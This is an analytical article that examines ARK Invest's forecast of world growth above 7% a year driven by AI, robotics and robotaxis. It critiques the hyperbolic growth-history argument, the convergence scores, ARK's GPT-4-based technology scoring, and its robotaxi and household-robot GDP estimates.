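# ARK Invest's forecast that AI and related technologies will lift world economic growth above 7% a year

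## What ARK forecasts and how the forecast has changed

ARK Invest is a US fund manager that buys shares in companies it expects to gain from new technology. Since 2024 it has forecast that the spread of AI, robots and driverless taxis (robotaxis) will lift world economic growth above 7% a year by 2030. The world economy has grown by about 3% a year for more than a century.

Cathie Wood, ARK's chief executive and chief investment officer, founded the firm in 2014. In ARK Invest's *Big Ideas 2026 Overview*, a recorded talk, she describes its work as the kind of research that investment banks used to do. Its best-known research is *Big Ideas*, a long slide report published every year since 2017. ARK Invest's *Big Ideas 2026* (2026) is the tenth. Brett Winton, ARK's chief futurist, is responsible for the opening chapter, on how the technologies together affect the economy, and the growth forecast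 is mainly his. ARK's funds hold shares in the kinds of company that its reports favour, so the firm stands to gain from optimism about them. Most of its slides carry a warning that its forecasts "cannot be relied upon".

The forecast is for growth in real GDP. Gross domestic product, or GDP, is the value of all the final goods and services an economy produces in a year. Flour sold to a baker is not counted separately, because the price of the bread already includes it. Nominal GDP is measured at current prices, so it rises with inflation even if production does not. Real GDP excludes price changes. If nominal GDP grows by 9% while prices rise by 1.6%, real GDP grows by about 7.3%. Differences between growth rates are measured in percentage points, so a rise from 3% to 7% is an increase of four percentage points, although the rate has more than doubled.

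### The forecast in the 2024, 2025 and 2026 editions

In ARK Invest's *Big Ideas 2024* (2024), Winton wrote that the world economy's real growth could accelerate from an average of 3% a year over the past 125 years to more than 7% a year "during the next 7 years". He expected robots to revive manufacturing, robotaxis to change transport and AI to make office workers more productive. He presented all of this as possible and gave no range or probability.

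The 2025 edition gave a more exact figure of 7.3% a year, compared with the 3.1% that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) expected. *The Great Acceleration* (Winton, 2026), the opening chapter of the 2026 edition, kept both numbers, which put ARK's forecast 4.2 points above what Winton calls the consensus. He expects capital investment, meaning spending on lasting assets such as data centres, software and vehicles, to add 1.9 points of growth by itself, a little under half of the gap. The rest would have to come from better returns on the new assets and from other innovations.

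A gap of four points in annual growth compounds into a much larger gap in output. Output that grows by 7.3% a year for five years ends up 1.073 to the fifth power, or 1.42, times as large. ARK often expresses growth as a tenfold time, the number of years output takes to grow tenfold, which equals the logarithm of 10 divided by the logarithm of one plus the growth rate. The table shows the five-year multiple and the tenfold time at the IMF's rate, ARK's rate, and 10%, the threshold for the "double digit" growth that Wood mentioned in August 2026.

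| Real growth a year | Rise in output over five years | Doubling time | Tenfold time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1% | 16% | 23 years | 75 years |
| 7.3% | 42% | 10 years | 33 years |
| 10% | 61% | 7 years | 24 years |

After five years, world output would be about 22% higher under ARK's forecast than under the IMF's. *Technology to Drive Economic Boom, Says ARK Invest*, a February 2024 article from Value the Markets, reports that ARK expects output to grow tenfold in roughly 30 years. That is a generous rounding, since growing tenfold in 30 years requires growth of 8% a year.

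ARK has barely changed its headline growth rate since 2024, but it has in effect moved the start of the boom two years later, which matters more than the change from "more than 7%" to 7.3%. The 2024 edition counts from 2023, and seven years of 7% growth would raise world output by 61% by 2030. The 2026 edition counts from 2025. If output grew at the old rate of 3% in 2024 and 2025 and then grows by 7.3% a year for five years, it will be 51% higher in 2030 than in 2023, or about 6% below the level in the 2024 edition. To reach that level after two years of 3% growth, the world economy would have to grow by an average of 8.6% a year for the remaining five.

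ARK bases a stock market forecast on faster growth. In the 2024 edition, the companies and cryptocurrencies in its five "innovation platforms" would rise in value from about $19 trillion to about $220 trillion by 2030, more than 60% of the value of world markets. The platforms are AI, robotics, energy storage, public blockchains and multiomics (the large-scale reading of biological data). ARK had already made a similar market forecast a year before the 7% growth figure appeared, when Fortune (2023) reported a total of $200 trillion by 2030 from the 2023 edition. In the 2026 edition, Winton forecasts that the innovation group will grow by 35% a year from 2025 to 2030 while the value of everything else on the market shrinks by 4% a year.

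### An average over five years or a rate in 2030

"More than 7% by 2030" can mean that growth will average more than 7% over the years up to 2030, or that it will reach that rate by 2030. ARK's two main spokespeople use it differently. Winton, in ARK Invest's *Big Ideas Great Acceleration*, his recorded talk on the 2026 chapter, expects growth to average more than 7% over the second half of the decade. Wood, in her own talk on the same edition, said that growth "will accelerate towards the 7% plus range by 2030". She is describing the rate at the end of the period rather than the average, and "towards" means that growth could still fall short of 7%.

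The two claims describe quite different economies. Suppose that growth starts from 3.1% in 2025 and rises in equal steps to 7.3% in 2030:

- 2026: 3.9%
- 2027: 4.8%
- 2028: 5.6%
- 2029: 6.5%
- 2030: 7.3%

Wood would be right, but Winton would be wrong by a wide margin, because growth over the five years would have averaged only 5.6% and output would have risen by 31% instead of 42%.

The 7.3% that ARK printed is most likely an average, as Winton said in his talk, and Wood's version is looser and easier to meet. The wording of the 2024 edition points to an average, because it compares the forecast with 3%, which is itself an average. The 2026 chart is less clear. Winton places the 7.3% at 2030, which looks like a rate for a single year, but the earlier values on the chart stand for whole eras. Another slide in his chapter supports reading it as an average. It shows nominal world GDP growing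 by an average of 9% a year between 2025 and 2030, up from 6.4% a year in the previous five years. If real growth averages 7.3%, that leaves about 1.6% a year for inflation. If real growth only reaches 7.3% at the end of the period, inflation would have to be about 3.2% a year, which is hard to reconcile with ARK's view that the new technologies push inflation down. Both calculations ignore exchange rates, which also affect nominal world GDP.

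The distinction also affects how soon anyone can check the forecast. Winton's claim is about a five-year average, so each year of ordinary growth raises the rate needed in the remaining years. If growth in 2026 is 3.1%, the next four years must average 8.4% for the five-year average to reach 7.3%. After a second such year, the last three must average 10.2%. Evidence against Winton's claim can therefore accumulate well before 2030. Wood's claim could still prove correct after four ordinary years if growth jumped in the fifth.

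Wood considers even 7% conservative. Going from 3% to 7% would multiply the growth rate by about two and a half, and she points out that the previous increase, around 1900, was fivefold.

### The 2026 outlook letter

A forecast of 6% to 8% also circulates under ARK's name, but it is for nominal growth in the United States alone. It comes from Wood (2026), *Cathie Wood's 2026 Outlook*, a New Year letter published on 15 January 2026. Wood opens the letter by writing that three years of "rolling recession" have turned the American economy into "a coiled spring", lines that TheStreet (2026) quoted in the original English in *Cathie Wood Sends Blunt 3-Word Message On Stock Outlook In 2026*.

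Wood builds the range from three parts. She expects productivity, the output from an hour of work, to grow by 5% to 7% a year over the next few years, the labour force to grow by about 1%, and inflation to be between -2% and +1%.

The parts do not simply add up to the total. Productivity and labour force growth together give real growth of 6% to 8%. Adding the full inflation range would widen nominal growth to a range of 4% to 9%. The range is narrower only if inflation is close to zero, or if the fastest productivity growth goes with falling prices (7 + 1 - 2 = 6) and the slowest with rising prices (5 + 1 + 1 = 7). The second case is close to Wood's argument that higher productivity lowers the labour cost of each unit and so holds prices down.

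A journalist who reports the 6% to 8% as real growth is therefore mislabelling it, though the number is close to right, at least for the United States. The components of Wood's forecast imply real US growth of 6% to 8%, or 5% to 7% using the other productivity forecast in the same letter, 4% to 6%. She also expects unemployment to rise from 4.4% to 5% or more in the short term. While unemployment is rising, employment would grow more slowly than the labour force, which would slow output growth.

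Applying the range to the world is the more serious mistake. The United States produces roughly a quarter of world output at market exchange rates, so four extra percentage points of American growth add only about one point to world growth. A world average of 7.3% would require simultaneous booms in China, India, Europe and most other places, and the letter doesn't forecast growth for any of them.

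Wood's forecast for 2026 alone was lower. *Cathie Wood Predicts 'Goldilocks' Boom In 2026* (Mishra, 2026), published two days before the letter, reported that she expected US real growth to surge toward 5% during the year, with inflation falling and perhaps turning into deflation.

### The posts of August 2026

Wood went further in the summer of 2026. She wrote on the social network X that the number of tokens (the small pieces of text that AI models process) had risen 25-fold in a year, and that this was likely to push real growth "toward double digit territory". She also complained that many clients and companies do not grasp what is happening. *Elon Musk Says, "The AI Riptide Is Already Underway"* (Tiarsmith, 2026) reproduces her text, which she added when sharing a post by Elon Musk, whose companies Tesla and SpaceX have large parts in ARK's forecasts. Musk had shared a thread that Winton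 began on 29 August, with the comment "The AI riptide is already underway". He replied to Wood, "You are right."

This forecast is well above anything in the January edition, but vaguer. Wood named no country or year, and "toward", as in her talk, allows for growth that falls short of that level. Her wording was still firmer than that of the printed reports. In 2024 Winton wrote that growth "could" pass 7%, whereas Wood now called double digits "likely". The "over 6%" growth that Tiarsmith's headline attributes to Wood comes from the January letter's range for nominal US growth, although the article itself distinguishes real from nominal growth.

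Her argument rests on the token count, which is ARK's own measure, not an official statistic. In a follow-up post she explained that investors hear "25-fold" and think of 25%, when it means 100 units becoming 2,500. That clarification is fair, but it doesn't show how growth in tokens translates into growth in GDP. Statisticians weight each product by what buyers spend on it, and AI computing has quickly become cheaper. Tiarsmith cites ARK's finding that the cost of running models fell by more than 90% while demand for AI computing rose about as steeply.

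The contribution of tokens to real growth depends heavily on which year's prices are used to weight them. If tokens made up 0.1% of all spending in one year, and the next year their number rose 25-fold while their price fell by 90%, the increase would add 2.4 percentage points to real growth at the first year's prices, but only about a quarter of a point at the second year's. Official methods generally give a figure between the two. Even that overstates the contribution, because many of the buyers are businesses, and what a business uses up in making something else, such as a baker's flour, is not a final good. Those tokens raise GDP only to the extent that the businesses produce more with them, and Wood's post contains no estimate of that.

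## The argument from the long history of economic growth

Wood's token count covers a single year, but ARK's older argument for faster growth covers many thousands. Winton treats growth of 3% as the latest in a series of rates, each higher than the one before. In his ARK Invest talk on the 2026 chapter, he said that a burst of new technology changes "the equilibrium level of GDP growth" and that another such change would be "consistent with history". Set out as premises, the argument runs:

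1. World economic growth has jumped several times.
2. Each jump followed a wave of new technology.
3. The jumps have come closer and closer together.
4. AI, robotics and the other innovation platforms are a new wave, so another jump is due.

The third premise matters most for a forecast about 2030. The first two could be true even if the next jump came in 2150.

### Two versions of the history

ARK gave its fullest account in a February 2024 newsletter, *Technology Could Cause A Transformational Acceleration In Economic Growth*. The newsletter measures growth by how long the economy takes to grow tenfold, and attributes each shortening of that time to particular inventions. The last column converts these times into annual growth rates.

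| Period | Technologies ARK credits | Tenfold time | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AD 1 to 1000 | Waterwheel, concrete | 16,500 years | 0.014% |
| 1000 to 1500 | Plough for heavy soils | 1,600 years | 0.14% |
| Enlightenment and first industrial revolution | Steam engine | 720 years | 0.32% |
| Second industrial revolution | Combustion engine, telephone, electricity, railways | 150 years | 1.5% |
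| Since about 1950 | Integrated circuit, personal computer, internet | 65 years | 3.6% |
| ARK's forecast to 2030 | The innovation platforms | about 30 years | 8% |

The newsletter's claim that forecasters who expect no acceleration are in effect predicting "a rendition of the dark ages" is exaggerated. ARK estimates that the world economy would take nearly three times as long to grow tenfold under their forecasts as under its own. That implies growth of about 2.7% a year, not far below the average since 1900.

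The chart in Winton (2026), in *ARK Big Ideas 2026*, has different numbers. It shows the same five historical rates as the 2025 edition (0.037%, 0.14%, 0.3%, 0.6% and 3%), followed by the forecast of 7.3%. The only dates on it are 100,000 BC and 2030. In her talk for ARK Invest, Wood said growth averaged 0.6% over the 400 years to 1900 and 3% over the 125 years since. If the chart uses the same periods, the 0.3% must describe a period before 1500, probably 1000 to 1500, and the 0.14% probably describes the first millennium AD.

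On that reading, ARK's chart shows growth of 0.14% in the first millennium, ten times the 0.014% in the newsletter. The 0.14% could instead apply to the years 1000 to 1500, as it does in the newsletter, but then the 0.3% would have to cover centuries for which Wood gives 0.6%.

How large the jumps in growth look also depends on where ARK divides the eras. Wood's fivefold jump around 1900, from 0.6% to 3%, depends on averaging the 19th century with three much slower centuries. The newsletter starts its latest era around 1950, which makes the last jump a little over twofold, from 1.5% to 3.6%.

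The date of 100,000 BC cannot be right for the start of growth at 0.037% a year. Growth at that rate for 100,000 years would multiply output about 10,000 trillion times (1.00037 to the power of 100,000 is roughly 10 to the 16th). Any reasonable estimate of world output in the year 1 would then imply that the whole world produced less than a thousandth of a cent a year in 100,000 BC. The rate does fit the period from about 10,000 BC, when farming began, to the year 1.

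### The estimates behind the charts

No one recorded world output in the Middle Ages, so economists multiply a rough estimate of population by a rough estimate of income per person. One of ARK's main sources is *Estimating World GDP, One Million B.C.* (1998), by the Berkeley economist DeLong, who took his population figures from earlier work. Between 1820 and the Second World War, world population grew faster when income per person was higher. DeLong assumed that the same relationship held in earlier times and used it to infer incomes from population growth. His output estimates for the years before 1820 therefore depend on population figures for both population and income, with very little independent evidence about production.

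DeLong found that most population estimates agree closely, but he warned that this doesn't make them correct. The estimates also share sources. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) notes that the economic historian Angus Maddison, another of ARK's sources, drew heavily on a single 1978 work by McEvedy and Jones for everything before 1500. When Equitable Growth's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.-Present [1998]* (2014) reprinted DeLong's paper, he wrote that it was time to update it, but ARK was still citing the 1998 version in 2026.

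Estimates of economic growth in the first millennium depend heavily on the source. In DeLong's table, world output rises by 91% between the years 1 and 1000, or 0.065% a year. The newsletter's figure for how long output took to grow tenfold implies a rise of only 15%. Most of the gap probably comes from the starting population. DeLong puts the population in the year 1 at 170 million, whereas *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) gives Maddison's estimate as 231 million. Population growth from Maddison's 231 million to DeLong's 265 million in the year 1000 would be 15%.

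DeLong's table also contradicts the idea that growth sped up in every era. World output nearly tripled in the thousand years before the year 1 and less than doubled in the thousand years after it, so growth slowed in the age of the waterwheel and concrete. The newsletter doesn't show this slowdown because its history starts in AD 1. Output was also no higher in the year 400 than in the year 1, and it fell by 19% between 1100 and 1300.

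Even so, the evidence that growth has accelerated is strong. Growth in the 20th century was about 75 times as fast as in the ten thousand years before the year 1, and no plausible correction to the medieval figures would remove a difference that large. But a forecast for 2030 needs the exact path of the acceleration, and the evidence for that is weak.

### The axis that ends in 2050

The newsletter's chart spaces years by the logarithm of the number of years left until 2050. The years 1050, 1950 and 2040 are 1,000, 100 and 10 years before 2050, so they are evenly spaced. On an ordinary time axis starting in 100,000 BC, the last two centuries would be too thin to see.

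If the time left until 2050 and the growth rate are both plotted on logarithmic scales, a growth rate that doubles whenever the time left halves appears as a straight line. This is called hyperbolic growth. Exponential growth has a constant rate and output stays finite, whereas in hyperbolic growth the rate keeps rising and the formula reaches infinity on a particular date. Using an axis that counts down to 2050 sets that date in advance.

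The method closely resembles work at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a charitable funder that ARK's 2026 chart lists as a source. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) fitted a curve of this kind to estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. When he added randomness to allow for wars, plagues and other shocks, output in the model reached infinity in a median year of 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years on either side.

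ARK acknowledges how much depends on the end date. It says in its newsletter that the scaling is "doing a lot of the work", that it tuned the axis to give the best fit, and that slight changes to the regression could shift the timing. The 2026 edition includes none of these caveats beside its chart, and it labels the axis as years until 2030. That label is probably a mistake, because it would put the 2030 forecast at zero, which can't be plotted on a logarithmic axis.

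### A worked version of the curve

The newsletter gives no equation, but a simple one comes close to ARK's numbers. The calculation here is an illustration, not ARK's own regression. Let g be the growth rate in year t, T the year in which the formula reaches infinity, and k a constant:

g = k / (T - t)

Average growth between year a and year b is then:

k × ln[(T - a) / (T - b)] / (b - a)

If T is 2050, it was 150 years away in 1900 and 26 years away in 2024. The natural logarithm of 150/26 is 1.753, and dividing that by 124 years gives 0.01413. Average growth over the period is k times this number, so to match average growth of 3% a year, k must be 0.03 divided by 0.01413, or 2.12.

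The same k of 2.12 gives a forecast of 9.3% growth a year between 2024 and 2030. Over those six years, the time left falls from 26 years to 20. The natural logarithm of 26/20 is 0.262, and multiplying it by k and dividing by six gives 0.093.

The table repeats the calculation for two other end dates. The periods beside ARK's rates are the likely ones worked out above. The DeLong column uses his series without its adjustment for new kinds of goods.

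| Period | ARK's chart | DeLong | T = 2040 | T = 2050 | T = 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC to AD 1 | 0.037% | 0.039% | 0.030% | 0.038% | 0.067% |
| 1 to 1000 | 0.14% | 0.065% | 0.12% | 0.14% | 0.25% |
| 1000 to 1500 | 0.3% | 0.10% | 0.22% | 0.27% | 0.47% |
| 1500 to 1900 | 0.6% | 0.56% | 0.58% | 0.69% | 1.06% |
| 1900 to 2024 | 3% | 3.0% (to 2000) | 3% (fitted) | 3% (fitted) | 3% (fitted) |
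| 2024 to 2030 | 7.3% (forecast) | none | 13.4% | 9.3% | 5.3% |

If T is 2050, a single constant fitted to the last 124 years gives growth rates close to all four of ARK's earlier rates. This fit is impressive and explains why the chart persuades people, but 2040 also fits tolerably, and it comes closer than 2050 to DeLong's estimates in three of the four early periods. Moving the end date from 2050 to 2040 raises the forecast from 9.3% to 13.4% a year. ARK's 7.3% corresponds to an end date of about 2062, close to the late edge of Roodman's range. The early edge, 2031, would give growth of 41% a year. The historical data aren't good enough to distinguish between these forecasts.

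The formula also has to fail before 2050, when it implies infinite output. Under it, output more than quadruples each time the years left until 2050 halve: between 2030 and 2040, again by 2045, and again by the middle of 2047. Anyone who uses the curve must therefore assume that output will fall below it before 2050, but the formula provides no way to estimate when.

World economic growth may have already stopped following the curve. With T at 2050, the formula passes 3% in about 1979 and reaches 8.2% in 2024, but actual growth stayed near 3%. Fitting the formula to average growth over the whole of 1900 to 2024 hides this gap, because the formula then matches the average but not how growth changed within the period. ARK is forecasting that growth will return to a curve it has been falling below for decades.

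Roodman recounts that in 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to world population and predicted, evidently as a joke, that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half.

### Why growth stopped accelerating

The most serious evidence against the historical argument comes from the richest economies. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, states that income per person at the frontier (the countries with the most advanced technology, usually represented by the United States) has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. World growth is higher because it also includes population growth and poorer countries catching up. Electricity, cars, computers and the internet all arrived during those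 150 years, and frontier growth did not settle at a higher rate after any of them. That counts directly against the second premise. New technology may be what keeps growth at 2%, in which case another wave of it would only maintain that rate.

Davidson attributes both the long acceleration and the steady growth since then to population. For most of history, more output fed more people, more people had more ideas, and more ideas raised output again. Roodman illustrates how this loop speeds up with an economy that starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, it doubles all four inputs. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output quadruples. The economy can then invest four times as much, so in the next generation every input triples and output rises ninefold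 to 36.

Before 1800 this acceleration came largely from population growth, since most people lived barely above subsistence. *A Compact Mathematical Model* notes that population growth alone would have made world output grow hyperbolically, even if the surplus each person produced had not risen.

The loop broke around 1880, when people in the leading economies began to have fewer children as they grew richer, so extra output no longer produced extra researchers. Capital and technology kept growing, but the feedback between them was too weak to keep raising the growth rate. Davidson adds, in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, that new ideas get harder to find, so even holding growth steady requires an exponentially growing population. The theory therefore predicts the steady growth rate seen since 1880.

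The population account is better than ARK's because it explains the years that don't fit the pattern of accelerating growth. ARK's newsletter attributes the acceleration to particular inventions and gives population no role. But the population account also removes the simplest reason to expect another jump in growth. If earlier acceleration depended on births, and birth rates are falling, the pattern should not continue by itself.

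Davidson replies that AI could restore this feedback loop. If AI systems could substitute very effectively for people in both production and research, more output would pay for more AI systems, which would produce more ideas and so raise output further. He also argues that many models built to explain steady modern growth predict explosive growth once capital can replace labour in this way. He defines explosive growth as more than 30% a year, far above anything ARK forecasts, and judges it "plausible but far from certain" by 2100.

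This argument gives ARK's forecast some support, with two qualifications. First, the mechanism needs AI that replaces most human labour, including that of researchers. Robotaxis and data centres add to capital, and capital alone runs into diminishing returns. Second, Davidson is writing about a whole century, and for the near future he gives more weight to steady growth because the data for it are more recent and better. He also considers stagnation highly plausible, since slower population growth will eventually mean fewer new researchers. In the expert survey he cites, every participant thought it 90% likely that growth in income per person would average less than 5% a year to 2100. Davidson notes that the survey gave them no information about the longer acceleration or about AI.

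### One smooth curve or several eras

Researchers also disagree about whether growth accelerated continuously or in steps. Some see the agricultural and industrial revolutions as bumps on a smooth curve. Others divide history into a few eras, each with a fairly steady growth rate, and argue that the changes between them had particular causes that need not recur on schedule.

Roodman tested the smooth curve by fitting it only to the data before a given date and checking where the next observation fell in the range it predicted. The observations for 1820, 1870 and 1913 were all above the 90th percentile, and the four since 1990 were all unusually low. A good model's errors would be random, so these runs suggest that the industrial revolution was a real break and that recent decades are different again. However, Roodman (2026) argues in support of the smooth curve that economic theory explains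 accelerating growth more easily than constant growth. That paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, updates the earlier work and again puts the median date of infinite output at 2047.

The data are too poor to settle whether economic growth has followed an accelerating pattern. Holden Karnofsky relied on that pattern in his essays about AI. In Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, he calls the past a "reasonable (though ambiguous) fit" with it and directs readers to a long exchange with the critic Ben Garfinkel.

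The dispute matters for ARK's forecast because ARK draws on both sides. It takes the jumps caused by new technologies from the theory of separate eras, and their timing from the smooth curve. Someone who believes in separate eras would have to estimate the next jump from the lengths of past eras, not from an axis that counts down to 2050. ARK's chart appears to show that the last three complete eras lasted about 1,000, 500 and 400 years. If the present era lasted half as long as the one before it, growth would jump in about 2100. Three intervals are too few to support that date, let alone to single out the five years after 2025.

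ARK also bases its forecast on its research into individual technologies. Immediately after conceding in the newsletter how much the axis matters, ARK says that this research makes it comfortable with its forecast, and that robots and robotaxis alone could deliver almost all of the acceleration.

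## How the new technologies are supposed to raise output

In its research on individual technologies, ARK scores how much each one helps the others and works through cases, mainly robotaxis and household robots, to show how a product would enter GDP. Only the cases can support a growth figure, because the scores measure market value.

### Convergence scores

ARK regards its five innovation platforms as what economists call general purpose technologies, such as steam power and electricity. To qualify, a technology must fall steeply in cost, find uses in many industries and lead to further inventions. In the 2026 edition, Winton divides the platforms into 15 technologies, three per platform. Robotics, for example, covers humanoid robots, specialised robots and reusable rockets.

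ARK uses the term "convergence" for the way progress in one technology raises the value of another. ARK Invest's *Big Ideas 2023* (2023) scores each pair of technologies by how far progress in the first could increase the market value of the second. A score of 1 means a tenfold increase, so 2 means a hundredfold and 0.3 a doubling. The scores for neural networks, the software behind modern AI, added up to 4.3, more than twice the total for any other technology. That is equivalent to multiplying the value of four other technologies by ten and doubling the value of one more. Self-driving vehicles stood to gain most from progress in other technologies, with a total of 2.2, or a market about 160 times larger.

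Winton combines all the scores into a "network density", the strength of the links as a percentage of the theoretical maximum. It rose by 20% in 2024 and by 35% in 2025 but remains below 40 out of 100. AI is still the main catalyst, and robotics gained the most importance in 2025.

The 35% rise is a change in ARK's opinions, so a promising idea can raise the density years before it produces anything. One of the new links, for example, is the idea of using reusable rockets to put AI chips into orbit, which Winton says emerged in the second half of 2025. He thinks it could raise demand for the rockets up to 60-fold compared with ARK's earlier model, but at today's launch costs, computing in orbit would cost about 30% more than on the ground.

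Even accurate scores would be weak evidence about output. A company's market value depends on the profits investors expect, and those profits can grow if the company takes customers from its rivals. In her 2026 talk for ARK Invest, Wood forecast that robotaxis would create $34 trillion of market value by 2030, and said in the same passage that the number of cars produced could fall.

### Scoring the economic impact with GPT-4

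ARK has also tried to estimate economic impact directly. In *Disruptive Innovation*, Winton (2019) measured how widely economic historians accept past inventions as general purpose technologies. The steam engine and electricity scored 10 out of 10, and the internet 6. He gave every technology the same 35-year productivity curve, scaled by its score. The curve is negative for about the first seven years, while businesses replace old equipment and learn to use the new.

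Historians have not yet scored today's technologies, so ARK guessed the scores they would eventually give. Blockchain received a 7 and neural networks a 6. The 14 current technologies scored 48 in total, compared with 62 for the 16 earlier ones, and ARK dated 12 of the 14 to the years between 2004 and 2015. Putting so many points in so few years was bound to produce a very large wave, and Winton's was three times as high as any before it. He acknowledged that using the same curve for every technology was an obvious weakness and that some historians doubt the whole theory.

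For the 2024 edition, ARK Invest did much of the scoring with GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, which it prompted to survey general purpose technologies and score the impact of each. Economists have measured the effects of only some of these technologies. ARK matched those measurements to the model's scores and used the result to convert the other scores into percentage points a year. It then applied the same adoption curve to every technology, as in 2019.

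This kind of tuning sets how much growth a given score stands for. It can't show whether the score for humanoid robots or cryptocurrencies is right, since there is no measured effect to compare it with. For a technology that few people use yet, GPT-4 can draw only on what people have written about its prospects. The chart also adds consumer surplus, the value buyers get beyond what they pay, to GDP growth, so its totals can't be compared with the 7% forecast.

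ARK Invest's 2024 white paper, *Platforms Of Innovation*, makes the same case at greater length. It concluded that today's technologies would have roughly twice the yearly impact of those behind the second industrial revolution, according to Forrester (2024) in *Study: AI, Intelligent Devices to fuel economic growth*. Five years earlier, ARK had estimated that the impact would be three times as large.

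Another slide in the 2024 edition considered how soon AI would be capable enough, using forecasts from Metaculus, a website where people predict future events. The forecasts were for a single system that could pass a two-hour conversation test, answer questions across many fields and assemble a model car from instructions. Before GPT-3, forecasters expected such a system to take 80 years, but after GPT-4 they expected it to take eight. ARK drew one line assuming the latest forecast was right and another assuming forecasters would keep overestimating the wait. The second line is a reasonable warning about the forecasts, but an invention affects GDP only once people use it widely.

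### Four ways for a robotaxi to raise GDP

In his 2026 talk for ARK Invest, Winton described four channels through which a new technology raises growth. With robotaxis they work as follows:

- **Capital investment:** fleet operators buy new vehicles.
- **Higher returns:** each vehicle covers eight times the distance of a private car.
- **Unpaid work becomes paid:** people who used to drive themselves pay for rides. Winton values unpaid driving in the United States at more than $4 trillion a year in wages, and expects passengers to pay some fraction of that.
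- **Freed time:** former drivers can work or relax on the way.

The second channel undermines the first, because if each car does the work of eight, the country needs fewer cars. Wood estimates that 24 million robotaxis could cover every urban mile driven in the United States. At the current rate of 15 million a year, that is less than two years of American car sales.

ARK's fullest figures for robotaxis come from Keeney (2023), in *Autonomous Taxis May Have The Most Impact On GDP Of Any Innovation*. She estimated that they could add a net $26 trillion a year to world GDP by 2030:

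| Effect of robotaxis | Change in yearly world GDP |
|---|---|
| Time freed from driving | +$17 trillion |
| Fares | +$9 trillion |
| Work by people whom accidents would have kept from their jobs | +$3 trillion |
| Vehicle sales to fleets | +$1 trillion |
| Fewer sales of private cars | -$1.8 trillion |
| Less spending on fuel and maintenance | -$1.2 trillion |
| Fewer repairs and hospital stays, cheaper insurance | -$1 trillion |

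Keeney put the total gain from robotaxis at about 20% of world GDP, or two to three points of growth a year. Nearly two-thirds of it, $17 trillion, is the value of passengers' freed time. She counts that time whether they answer emails or stream films. A monthly film subscription costs the same however much the subscriber watches, so many of those hours would add nothing to GDP. The rest of the gain would add about one point of growth a year between 2023 and 2030, and even this requires robotaxis to take over much of the world's driving by 2030.

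### The 1.9 points from investment

Winton credits capital investment alone with 1.9 of the 4.2 percentage points by which ARK's forecast exceeds the IMF's. Investment is part of GDP, so building a data centre counts as output in the year it happens. But investment adds to growth only if it is higher than the year before. Suppose GDP is 100 and technology investment is 4. If that investment rises to 6 and nothing else changes, GDP grows by 2%. If it stays at 6 the next year, it adds nothing to growth. To keep GDP growing faster than other spending, investment has to take a larger share of GDP every year.

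ARK shows no derivation of the 1.9 points, but Wood's figures nearly reproduce it. She puts current technology investment at about the level of the early car boom, 3% to 4% of GDP, and expects it to reach 12%. If it rises from 3.5% to 12% in five years while all other spending grows at the IMF's 3.1%, other spending falls from 96.5% of GDP to 88%. GDP then ends up 9.7% higher (96.5/88 = 1.097) than if it had grown only as fast as other spending, a gain of 1.9 points a year. The Japanese edition of the slide applies the 1.9 points to the next ten years, but by this calculation that would take technology investment to nearly 20% of GDP.

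The calculation assumes that the new investment displaces no other spending. Winton argues that the money was previously held as cash by large technology companies. But building data centres takes electricians, chip factories and power stations, and most of those were already in use. If half the new investment displaces other spending, its contribution to growth falls to about one percentage point.

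Because the forecast is for world growth, the boom also has to be worldwide. Wood expects annual spending on data centres to rise from $500 billion to $1.4 trillion by 2030. World GDP was already above $100 trillion in 2022, according to an IMF estimate cited by Fortune, so the increase would add less than 0.2 percentage points a year to world growth. Investing 12% of world GDP would mean spending more than $12 trillion a year, most of it on AI software, robotaxis and data centres in orbit. If Wood meant 12% of American GDP, the effect on world growth would be about a quarter as large.

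ARK's main precedent is the railways. Wood says that American railway investment reached 5% to 6% of GDP in the 19th century, about half the share ARK expects this time. The real difference is greater, because Winton's chart measures past booms against American GDP but data centres and robotaxis against world GDP. Winton says that railways worked through all four channels: they attracted capital, earned unusually high returns, replaced journeys on foot or horseback with paid travel, and saved people time. All this is plausible, but ARK estimates that the world economy grew by only 1.5% a year in the era of railways, electricity and the combustion engine.

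The railway comparison is also hard to reconcile with ARK's earlier work. ARK treated the investment stage of a new technology as a drag on growth in 2019 and 2024, but as a boost in 2026. Both effects can happen at once, since construction adds to spending immediately while businesses take years to use new equipment well. In that case, though, ARK should subtract the drag from the 1.9 points.

Subtracting investment's contribution leaves 2.3 percentage points of annual growth for the other three channels. The boom in the example would create extra capital worth about a quarter of one year's GDP. If that capital produced output worth 10% of its cost each year, it would raise GDP by about 2.5% by 2030, or half a point a year. To supply all 2.3 points, it would have to produce output worth nearly half its cost every year.

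AI revenue has grown fast enough to make high returns conceivable. The 2026 edition puts OpenAI's annualised revenue at $20 billion in 2025 and its rival Anthropic's at $9 billion, up from $1.7 billion for the two together in 2023. Their revenue is still small next to the $500 billion spent on data centres each year, although customers may gain far more from AI than they pay for it.

### A robot in every home

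Winton's most detailed case is a humanoid robot in an American home. The average homeowner pays $2,600 a year for cleaners, electricians and similar help, which GDP includes. The household also does work of its own that would cost $65,000 at average wages, which GDP leaves out. With a robot, Winton estimates that GDP would record about $62,000:

- $20,000 for a year's share of the cost of the robot
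- $3,600 for running it on jobs the household used to pay for
- $7,100 for running it on jobs that nobody did before, such as tidying the sock drawer
- $31,000 from the owners' freed time, half of which they spend in paid work

Across 90 million owner-occupied homes, that comes to $5.6 trillion, which ARK rounds up to $6 trillion, or about 20% of American GDP. If 80% of households bought a robot within five years, American growth would rise by nearly three percentage points a year. Winton describes a rise from 2–3% now to 5–6%.

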